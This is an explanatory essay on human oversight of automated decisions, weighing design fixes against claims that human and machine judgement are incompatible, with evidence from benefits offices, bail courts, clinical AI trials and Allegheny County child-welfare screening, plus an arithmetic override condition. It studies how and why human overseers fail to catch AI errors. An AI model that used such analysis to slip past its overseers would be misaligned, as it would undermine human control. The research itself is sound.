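# Human oversight of automated decisions: can better design repair it, or are human and machine judgement incompatible?

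## What is a human in the loop, and what is the dispute about?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person checks what a computer system decides or recommends and has the power to change it. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and software firms all use it, usually under the name "human in the loop". Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that it is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. The people checking often miss errors, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame how organisations design the system and the checker's job. Others suspect that human and computer decision-making differ in ways that no design can overcome.

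### A benefits office

Suppose a government office pays unemployment benefit to several thousand people. A program compares each claim with tax and employment records and flags the ones that look fraudulent. A caseworker opens every flagged file. Payment stops if she confirms the flag and continues if she rejects it.

Each flag is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person or case that a computer system makes or largely settles through its recommendation. The caseworker formally decides, but if she confirms nearly every flag, the program has largely settled the outcome before she opens the file. She is the overseer, the person responsible for checking the system's output (elsewhere a judge, a doctor or an engineer). The claimant is the decision subject. When the caseworker rejects a flag, she makes an override, a decision that departs from the system's output. Automation bias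 is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it misses, without enough independent checking. The caseworker shows it when she confirms a flag mainly because it is there, or when she is handling ordinary claims and passes a forged payslip because no flag appeared.

In this office the caseworker is a human in the loop, because nothing happens to a flagged claimant until she acts. If the program stopped payments by itself, and she watched a list of stopped payments and could restart any of them, she would be a human on the loop. Flagged claimants would then go without their money while she was out ill, whereas under the current arrangement they keep it until she returns.

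*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. This arrangement can handle large volumes of decisions, but individual harm comes to light late. Usage is not settled. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone who can intervene in a particular decision as in the loop, including some people whom others would describe as on the loop. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, so a caseworker who rubber-stamps every flag is still a human in the loop.

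### What oversight is meant to deliver

For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) read 41 policy documents from around the world and found in them a hope of combining the accuracy and consistency of a program with the flexibility of an official who looks at the case. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the person, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and preserving a job. Most of the debate concerns four aims.

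The most obvious purpose of a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check. If no reply came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so we cannot credit the reviewers with the whole gap.

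Oversight is also supposed to bring attention to the individual case. Suppose a claimant missed three reporting dates because she was in hospital. The flag on her file is correct under the rule, but stopping her money would still be wrong. She needs an official with discretion, the freedom to depart from a general rule in a particular case. Green points out that such officials face a constant conflict, because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and no formula settles the balance.

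Another reason to involve a human is answerability. Someone should be able to give reasons for the decision and take the blame if it is bad. A further reason is respect for the person the decision is about. A contributor to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that public bodies owe people a hearing before someone who can feel what the loss of benefits would mean.

These aims can conflict. A caseworker who has ninety seconds per file remains answerable for every decision but catches almost no mistakes. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the impact when the whole system fails, as the front of a car does in a crash. With plenty of time and wide discretion, the caseworker may treat the woman from the hospital justly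 but also, without noticing, go easier on claimants who remind her of her sister, so that similar cases get different outcomes. If the program makes fewer mistakes without her, an office that cares only about accuracy, the easiest of the four aims to count, would remove her. An office that thinks claimants deserve a hearing would keep her and accept the extra mistakes. Crootof and colleagues recognise that a regulator may want a person in the process regardless of performance, or even if performance suffers. So nobody can say whether oversight "works" without first saying which aim they have in mind.

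### The trouble with the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" may be part of the problem. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to the engineering of remotely operated machines, and reproduces a diagram from a 1978 paper on undersea vehicles. In the diagram, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the motors, and an extension of the same circuit lets a person monitor, steer or reprogram the machine. This return path makes the circuit a loop, and Wilson and colleagues find it missing from decision systems. In the benefits office, data arrive from employers, the tax authority and the claimant, and a decision goes out as a letter, but nothing returns to where it started.

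In everyday speech, being "in the loop" also means being kept informed, as when a colleague copies you on an email, and you normally don't have to do anything. Wilson and colleagues argue that talk of a human in the loop confuses this meaning with control, so that a person who merely sees the output sounds like one who controls the machine. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing, meaning language that puts a system in the best light without disclosing what the person in it does.

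An office could build the return path by sending every rejected flag to the developers, who would retrain the program on them. Wilson and colleagues accept that systems which learn from human feedback contain a real loop, but reply that people designed such loops to teach the machine, not to provide oversight. Their practical complaint probably matters more than the history of the metaphor. They object that the phrase leaves out who the person is, what they can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, American bills also leave it unclear whether the person must be there by default or only on request, and whether they make the decision or hear the appeal.

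Crootof and colleagues make a different criticism, that drawing the loop tightly around the final decision hides the other people who shaped it. Somebody chose the records that the benefits program uses, and somebody set the score above which it flags a case. The official who set the score has probably decided more cases than the caseworker ever will. Meg Leta Jones, who studies law and technology, goes further, arguing that humans will always be in the loop somewhere, so laws should be designed to treat people and machines as interdependent.

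### The design view

The design view starts from the idea that if people are involved in every part of a system, every part involves choices that someone could have made differently. It holds that oversight fails because systems, tasks or institutions are badly designed, and that better design can repair it.

Its method is human-centred design, which means building a system around the abilities, needs and working conditions of the people who use it or are affected by it, and testing it with them. The usual reference is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in 2025. The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it also covers people who never use the system, such as the claimant. Its six principles are to start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and surroundings, involve users throughout, let their evaluations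 drive the design, repeat the cycle, consider the whole experience of use, and form a team with mixed skills. In the benefits office, designers would sit with caseworkers, try a mock-up on old files whose true answers they know, see which wrong flags the caseworkers miss, change the screen or the workload, and try again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies this approach to overseers themselves, using workshops in which participants help to design the interface.

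The standard, however, aims at usability, which ISO defines as users reaching specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. If the goal is to clear files, a large green "confirm" button counts as excellent design, so someone has to specify that the goal is to find wrong flags.

The strongest argument for the design view is that poor design contributed to past failures that first looked like human error. Crootof and colleagues describe several such disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but an instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel after its crew lost track of which station was steering; the notice that would have told them was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with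 homicide. In both cases, someone else in the same position might well have done the same thing.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation must assign, train people for and give them time to do. It is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better jointly than either person or machine could alone. Each level depends on human, technical and organisational factors. They warn that if these are neglected, overseers become responsible for preventing harm without having the agency to do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise treats oversight as an organisational problem first and an interface problem second. The caseworker must know that she may override the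 program, and her training must include cases where it is known to be wrong. Overriding it must not hurt her career when she has a productivity target to meet. She needs to see the program's confidence and limits when she decides, and someone must review the cases where she agrees with it as well as those where she doesn't.

Very few offices look like that. Crootof and colleagues find that lawmakers have used almost none of the decades of research on how people work with machines, and Green finds that oversight policies seldom cite evidence that oversight works. A defender of the design view can therefore say that most failures so far happened where nobody had seriously tried to design oversight well. Aviation offers some encouragement, since airlines teach pilots how automation can fail and have them fly by hand now and then to keep their skills, according to The Straits Times. But oversight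 is easier in a cockpit, because a plane that is losing height gives unmistakable signs of it. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefit may never complain, so the official who approved the decision may not learn of the mistake.

### The incompatibility view

The incompatibility view is that oversight fails because human and computational decision-making differ in ways that design cannot remove. It combines three independent claims.

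One view is that human and machine judgement do not mix. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, write that "machine and human decision-making are not readily compatible", at least where the decision is about a person. Programs rely mainly on what records can quantify and apply it consistently. People consider circumstances, emotion and moral judgement, and make exceptions. When a program gives a claimant a high fraud score but the caseworker believes his story, she has no common scale for weighing the two, and the score has the advantage of looking objective. Solove and Matsumi are more careful than some who cite them, saying that they have yet to see a workable blueprint for combining the two kinds of judgement but leaving open the possibility of one. The incompatibility view needs the stronger claim that none is possible.

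Another argument is that watching a machine destroys the skills needed to watch it, which engineers call skill fade. A caseworker who once investigated claims from scratch now sees only the ones the program flags. After a few years she may have lost the ability to recognise a claim that is disorganised but honest, and her younger colleagues never acquired it. If the job itself wears the skill away, a training course at the start will not help for long. The obvious remedy is regular practice without the automation, as when pilots fly by hand, but every hour of practice uses up some of the labour that the automation saved.

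The remaining claim is that once a system is good enough, human correction lowers accuracy. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on any deep difference between people and machines. Suppose a program flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent and half the flags are wrong. The caseworker spots 60 per cent of the wrong flags and mistakenly overturns 10 per cent of the right ones. She clears 300 honest claimants and lets 50 fraudulent claims through, so her review produces 250 more correct decisions overall. Then the office buys a better program, which gets only 50 of its 1,000 flags wrong. With the same skill, she corrects 30 wrong flags and overturns 95 right ones, so the office makes 65 more mistakes than it would without her review.

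The example counts all mistakes equally, and perhaps it shouldn't. If cutting off an honest claimant is more than about 3.2 times as bad as paying a fraudulent one (95 divided by 30), the caseworker still does more good than harm. The example also holds her two rates fixed, whereas the design view proposes to change them. But Wilson and colleagues raise the possibility that in real systems, too, improved models may lead to worse results once a person is involved.

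The claims also point to different remedies. If human and machine judgement are incompatible, perhaps some decisions should go back to people entirely, and Solove and Matsumi conclude that good decisions depend on good humans. If human correction lowers accuracy, the caseworker should be removed from the decision instead. In *What It Means to Be Human in the Automated State*, Fink and Morozova (2026) ask the related question of whether legal tools built for dealings between people can be adapted or whether states need new ones.

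### What would tell the views apart

Both views imply that human oversight will fail in most offices today, so another example of a careless reviewer doesn't help decide between them. It would help to know whether oversight fails across different designs. If overseers still miss wrong flags when they have time, authority, good information and no penalty for overriding, the design view becomes hard to defend. Designers should agree in advance not to answer every failure by promising that the next version will work, and sceptics should agree not to dismiss every success as an easy case.

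A second sign is resistance to training. Solove and Matsumi cite research that complacency affects experts as much as novices and largely resists training, and an experiment in which warnings about a risk score's limits had no significant effect on people's decisions. Neither result settles the question, because a warning doesn't change the interface, the workload or the incentives. A more informative study would compare overseers who get a lecture with overseers who regularly practise catching planted errors.

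The arithmetic suggests a third question, which is whether oversight fails more as systems improve. Researchers can give the same overseers a weaker and a stronger program and see whether their corrections start to do harm with the stronger one. If they do, those who hold the design view must show that some change, such as sending the caseworker only the doubtful files, makes the corrections helpful again.

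All of this is easier to test for some decisions than for others. Later tests will usually show whether a scan contained a bleed, but no later test will show whether the office should have stopped payments to a woman who missed three appointments while she was in hospital.

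## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

When a decision has a checkable answer, researchers compare up to three scores on the same kind of case: the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. A good overseer should raise the joint score above the system's, because she corrects some of its mistakes and changes few of its right answers.

### Pooled experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported all three scores. They kept 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Participants included doctors, students and people paid online for small tasks. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, as the caseworker does in the benefits office.

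The experimenters measured success in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a slight correction for small samples. A *g* of zero means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What Vaccaro and colleagues compared | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
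|---|---|---|
| Person with system, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with system, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

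People did clearly better with a system's help than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average assisted person would outscore about 74 per cent of unassisted people. But a person and a system together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. On average, then, the experiments don't show complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both the person and the system working alone.

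In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Confirming or rejecting a flag is a decision task, so oversight belongs to the category with the worse results.

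The last row of the table matters more for oversight, because organisations usually buy a system believing it is better than their staff. Where the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, although people assisted by the system still did much better than people working without it (*g* = 0.74). A benefits office in that position would improve its decisions by giving its caseworkers the program and, on this measure, would improve them further by letting the program decide alone.

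People do catch some mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues gave participants a system that was right 73 per cent of the time, first on fake hotel reviews and then on photographs of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the system.

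Take 100 bird photographs. The system gets 27 wrong, and people using it get only 10 wrong, so they must have repaired at least 17 of its 27 mistakes, or 63 per cent. With 100 reviews, the 27 mistakes become 31. The participants must have spoiled at least four right answers, but they might have repaired ten mistakes and spoiled fourteen right answers, or repaired none at all. Joint accuracy is what remains after the repairs and the damage have offset each other, so a poor joint score can come from someone who notices a good many errors. (Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.)

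The average also hides differences between the results. Chance differences between samples would not explain about 98 per cent of the variation. The experiments are now old, as the newest appeared in mid-2023.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and concluded that the poor average result is partly due to how researchers ran the experiments. In the typical study, participants attended one session, had no practice cases, judged about 30 items and never learned which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition that gave participants this feedback. Relative to the better of the human or the machine alone, the two together scored +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Where participants also saw an explanation of the system's output, the figures were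 +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Both positive figures are compatible with zero, and no experimenter had given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback.

Their complaint against the experiments is fair, but it is a weaker defence of oversight in practice, because many overseers also work without feedback. A surgeon may tell a radiologist what the operation revealed, but a benefits caseworker may never learn of her mistakes, so the experiments without feedback seem to be the better model of her job.

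### Doctors and diagnostic systems

Medicine offers many studies of trained professionals, and their reported results are much more encouraging. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 121 (86 per cent) reported favourable results. The reviewers warn against treating this as a success rate. Researchers chose their own measures, such as time saved and staff acceptance of the tool, and few studies followed patients to see what happened.

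More seriously, most studies compared doctors who had the system with doctors who didn't. Strong and colleagues counted 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, and only 36 also reported how the system performed alone. The other 31 can't show whether doctors checked the system's answers or copied them, because a good system would produce a favourable result either way.

According to Strong and colleagues' summary, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon. It also found that the effect varies with how the clinician and system share the work and with the clinician's expertise. Successes include software for detecting bleeding inside the skull, which performed best as a second reader alongside a radiologist. Other systems raised so many false alarms that they added to the work of reviewing.

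Radiologists can also lose the benefit of a good system by giving it too little weight. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and a program both flag possible pneumonia because of the same faint shadow, a radiologist who counts their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence becomes too confident.

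Most of the older clinical work concerned programs that did one job, such as reading chest X-rays. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), cite an early result in which physicians using a language model did worse than the model alone, although language models might have been expected to make better partners because they can discuss almost any case. Research is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a positive trend when they pooled the available studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), but there were only ten, and only two of those measured diagnostic accuracy.

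*First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a randomised study of physicians using much newer models, and the pattern persists. Physicians improved modestly with assistance but still scored below the leading models working alone. In the cases where they measurably used the assistant, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and those who sent more messages did no better.

The researchers then read the transcripts and found that physicians had often left the assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their final answers. Had the physicians added every recommendation made by the assistant, GPT-5.4, to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the assistant. The physicians therefore knew things that were missing from the model's answers, and complementarity was possible. They fell short of it largely because they discarded good advice, which is not the failure most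 people worry about when a doctor oversees a machine.

### Following wrong advice

The more familiar worry is that the overseer will accept whatever the machine produces. Green reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that the vast majority of research showed that people could not reliably oversee algorithms. They struggled to judge how accurate a prediction was, so they relied on bad predictions and discounted good ones.

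Green gives examples of police trusting facial recognition too much, though nobody had ordered them to. In London, officers used live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. They were supposed to check each match before acting on it, but they judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong.

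Training might help people catch a machine's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of physicians who had already received some. Between June and August 2025, the researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

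Physicians could ignore the recommendations, but about 70 per cent in each group looked at them, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given faulty ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses by nearly 29 points in the cases where they occurred.

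The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Physicians given faulty advice received three bad recommendations in place of three good ones, and the results don't separate the effect of the bad advice from the effect of losing the good advice. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected more broadly in their reply to the trial that bad information from any source has this effect. To call the result automation bias, a researcher would need to show that physicians check a machine's advice less carefully than the same wrong advice from another source, such as a colleague.

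That seems right as a point about psychology, but it does little to defend oversight, because the overseer's job is to catch errors wherever they come from. If physicians are misled just as easily by each other, they are poor at checking anyone's conclusions, including a machine's.

Some evidence suggests that the source of a recommendation also affects how much people correct it. In an online experiment published in 2024, Sele and Chugunova gave participants recommendations from either an algorithm or another person, and let some participants adjust them before they took effect. Participants made smaller changes to the algorithm's recommendations than to the person's. They were also less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which is when intervention would have helped most.

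The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to consult a risk score only if it comes with written warnings about its limits. In 2021 Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested those warnings on lay people who judged past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings had no significant effect on whether participants would grant bail. This result may not hold for judges, who might see the same warning every week, but familiarity seems unlikely to make the warning more effective.

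In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, professionals in human resources and banking made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received discriminatory advice, and others received advice from a system built to be fair. The two groups followed the advice about equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

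A recruiter who checks a machine's hiring recommendations may be unable to catch its bias. A recommendation to hire one engineer rather than another may look reasonable on its own, and a preference for men appears only when someone compares a few hundred recommendations. The recruiter sees one pair of candidates at a time, which explains the missed mistake more than any lack of vigilance does.

### Overriding good advice

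An overseer can also make decisions worse by refusing to follow the system when it is right. Sele and Chugunova found that more people were willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. A manager can therefore offer staff an override to encourage them to accept a new program, but it may lead to more errors.

The best-known field evidence comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In many places an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant, if released, will for example miss a court date or be arrested again, and it recommends what to do. The judge can reject the recommendation.

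It is hard to tell whether the judge was right to disagree. Court records show whether a defendant she released came back to court, but nobody learns whether one she jailed would have. A judge who overrode every recommendation to release would therefore appear to have made no mistakes, however many of those defendants would have come back.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods for this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper that a journal has since accepted. They applied these methods to judges in one American city, using data that begin in October 2016 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose their overrides no better than chance.

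The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it, so human correction of a statistical prediction need not be harmful. These judges had the same kind of job as their colleagues, in the same city, and evidently noticed something that the algorithm did not. An average over all the judges would have hidden them. But because only a minority did better than the algorithm, the result also undermines the case for a law that gives every judge the same power to override, on the assumption that they will use it well.

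Accuracy here concerns misconduct before trial, which is only part of what a judge may care about. Suppose the algorithm rates a woman a poor risk, but the judge releases her because nobody else can look after her children. If the woman then misses her court date, the override counts as an error, though the judge may have known the risk and accepted it. Some of the 90 per cent may be pursuing aims that the study did not measure. That seems unlikely to be true of most of them, given how little their overrides differ from random choice.

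Public pressure changes how often judges override algorithmic recommendations without making them better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing a competitive partisan election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their old habits soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates barely changed.

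A judge may well follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. In Albright's account, the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the algorithm has some cover that a judge who ignored it lacks.

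The same incentive may help explain why, as Green found in several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so kept more people in jail. The public hears about defendants who reoffend after release, but not about those kept in jail who would have caused no trouble.

Judges also override recommendations unevenly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that after Kentucky introduced a risk tool as part of a bail reform, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the number of releases ultimately did not increase. In a 2023 version of the bail study, Albright reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more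 than others. Judges' use of the scores added to the disparity, beyond any bias in the scores themselves.

In Virginia, too, judges varied widely in whether and how they followed recommendations, and in how well they understood them. A defendant's treatment depended partly on which judge heard the case, although consistency is one of the main reasons for using an algorithm.

Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were unable to pick the right cases to override. If they simply overrode the machine less often, they would make fewer bad overrides but also fewer good ones. The physicians in *NOHARM*, who left out good suggestions, and the physicians in Pakistan, who accepted bad ones, had the same difficulty. Advice to be more sceptical would presumably have improved the decisions of the physicians in Pakistan and worsened those of the physicians in *NOHARM*.

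### The child-welfare screeners of Allegheny County

The most favourable field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the screener a score that estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green, who is generally pessimistic about oversight, acknowledges that staff were able to override many of the errors.

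This evidence deserves weight because it arose by accident. The screeners were doing their real jobs, did not know that a fault existed, and could have simply accepted the score on the screen. They also knew what the caller had reported. If people could not notice a machine's errors, the screeners should have accepted the faulty scores as readily as the sound ones.

But the errors were miscalculations. The researchers compared the displayed score with the score the tool would have shown if it had worked properly, so the screeners get credit for departing from a miscalculated score whether or not they were right about the family. A miscalculated score may clash with what the caller has just described. But when a tool works as intended and is still wrong, the case probably looks ordinary, and the screener may misjudge it for the same reason.

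That could be part of why the screeners look so much better than the bail judges. The judges had to find the cases where a working algorithm's best estimate was mistaken, while the screeners had to notice that a number made no sense. Many laws that require a human in the loop are meant to catch both kinds of error. The evidence from Allegheny County supports only the more modest claim that an experienced person can often tell when a machine has broken down.

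### Experts, novices and real offices

Professional experience helps people catch a machine's mistakes less than one might hope. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how well people and systems worked together. The failures in Pakistan, in the bail courts and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment all involved people doing, or simulating, the work they were trained for. Sele and Chugunova and Engel and Grgić-Hlača studied lay people, but their results are harder to dismiss on that ground because the professionals did not do much better. But the good judges and the Allegheny screeners were also professionals, and no experiment with people recruited online could have discovered them.

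Laboratory experiments can overstate or understate how well people catch a machine's mistakes at work. For the Pakistani physicians in the group given faulty advice, half the cases contained an error. The share would probably be far lower in a hospital, and a physician who had seen fifty sound recommendations in a row might check the next one less carefully than a physician who had just caught an absurd one. But the experiments also removed checks that a hospital doctor has. She can order another test, ask a colleague or wait until morning, and she has a patient in front of her who may not fit the diagnosis.

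Field studies avoid this artificiality, but researchers have trouble establishing which decisions were correct. The bail researchers needed new statistical methods to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and the Allegheny study depended on an accident. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to watch overseers in different organisations at work and survey them about how often they override decisions and what they think their role is. This would at least describe jobs that laws now require but nobody has studied closely.

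The override rate alone, however, doesn't show a regulator how many of the machine's mistakes people catch. Suppose two benefits offices each reject 3 per cent of a program's fraud flags. In the first office, 3 per cent of the flags are wrong, and the caseworkers reject exactly those. In the second, half the flags are wrong, and the caseworkers reject a few at random when the queue is short.

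## When do a person and a machine together do better than either alone?

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to a system that outperformed the person alone made the results worse on average. Carelessness may explain some of that, but a careful overseer can also lower accuracy, as the caseworker did after her office bought a better program. How good an overseer has to be to improve the results depends on how good the system is, and the relation is simple.

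### The override condition

Take a yes-or-no decision, in which anyone who rejects a wrong answer arrives at the right one. The system is right with probability *a*. The overseer overrides a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. After her review, the correct decisions are the right answers she left alone plus the wrong answers she overrode:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

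Without her, accuracy would be *a*. Her review therefore helps only if what she repairs, (1 − *a*)*h*, exceeds what she spoils, *af*. That is the same as requiring

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side measures how much more readily she overrides a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the odds that the system is right, which are 9 to 1 for a system that is 90 per cent accurate and 99 to 1 for one that is 99 per cent accurate.

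Suppose the program in the benefits office has flagged 1,000 claims as fraudulent, and a caseworker reviews them all.

| Program's accuracy (*a*) | Wrong flags overridden (*h*) | Right flags overridden (*f*) | *h*/*f* | Ratio needed | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 5 | 9 | 50 | 90 |
| 90% | 50% | 3% | 16.7 | 9 | 50 | 27 |
| 99% | 50% | 3% | 16.7 | 99 | 5 | about 30 |

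The caseworker in the bottom two rows has the same skill in both, but she does more harm than good once the program's accuracy passes about 94 per cent. At 99 per cent, even a caseworker who caught all 10 wrong flags in 1,000 would do more harm than good if she also overturned more than 10 of the 990 right ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar threshold by a different method, proving that in its model a sufficiently precise AI does better alone than with the person.

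A simpler form of the condition is that, in a yes-or-no decision, the overseer helps if more than half of her overrides are correct. In the top row she overrides 140 flags and is correct on 50 of them, so she does more harm than good. In the next row she overrides 77 and is correct on the same 50, so she helps. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same count to answers that AI systems reach by majority vote, calling the repairs "rescues" and the damage "regressions". Someone who overrides at random has *h* equal to *f*, so she worsens any system that is right more than half the time. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied were in roughly that position.

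A pair that passes this test does better than the system alone, but to be complementary it must also do better than the person alone. In the second row of the table joint accuracy is 92.3 per cent, so the caseworker and the program are complementary only if she would get fewer than 92.3 per cent of the claims right on her own.

Data from experiments give a rough check on how real people use AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When it was right and the person initially disagreed, which happened in 21 per cent of all cases, people took its advice only 34 per cent of the time. When it was wrong and the person disagreed, which happened in 13 per cent of cases, people kept their own correct answer 80 per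 cent of the time.

For every 1,000 cases, those figures imply that people would correct about 104 of the AI's wrong answers and spoil about 139 of its right ones. Most of the spoiled answers came from people who kept a wrong answer of their own. The ratio *h*/*f* is about 2.5, but it would have to exceed 3.3 for people with advice to outscore an AI of that accuracy. They would score about 73 or 74 per cent, above the 69 per cent they would score alone but below the AI's 77, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results. The figures are rounded averages over very different tasks, so they don't describe any single task well.

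### When one mistake is worse than the other

If wrongly stopping a payment is *k* times as bad as wrongly making one, the ratio the caseworker needs falls to *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *k*.

The caseworker in the top row spares 50 honest claimants and lets 90 fraudulent claims through, so her review does more good than harm only if refusing an honest claim is more than 1.8 times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. With the 99 per cent program and the same rates, she would spare 5 honest claimants and let 99 fraudulent claims through, so refusing an honest claim would have to be about 20 times as bad. The better caseworker, who spares 50 and lets 27 through, does more good than harm if the two mistakes are equally bad, but she does more harm than good in an office that considers paying a fraudulent claim twice as bad as refusing an honest one.

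The harm from a mistaken override depends partly on what happens next. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* points out that in pill dispensing a false alarm may cause only a minor disruption, while a missed error can lead to the wrong pills being dispensed. A false alarm does little harm there because it leads to a second look at the bottle. If a caseworker's override sent the file to a colleague for review instead of settling the claim, her mistaken overrides would take up some staff time but cause very few wrong payments.

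### What the condition assumes

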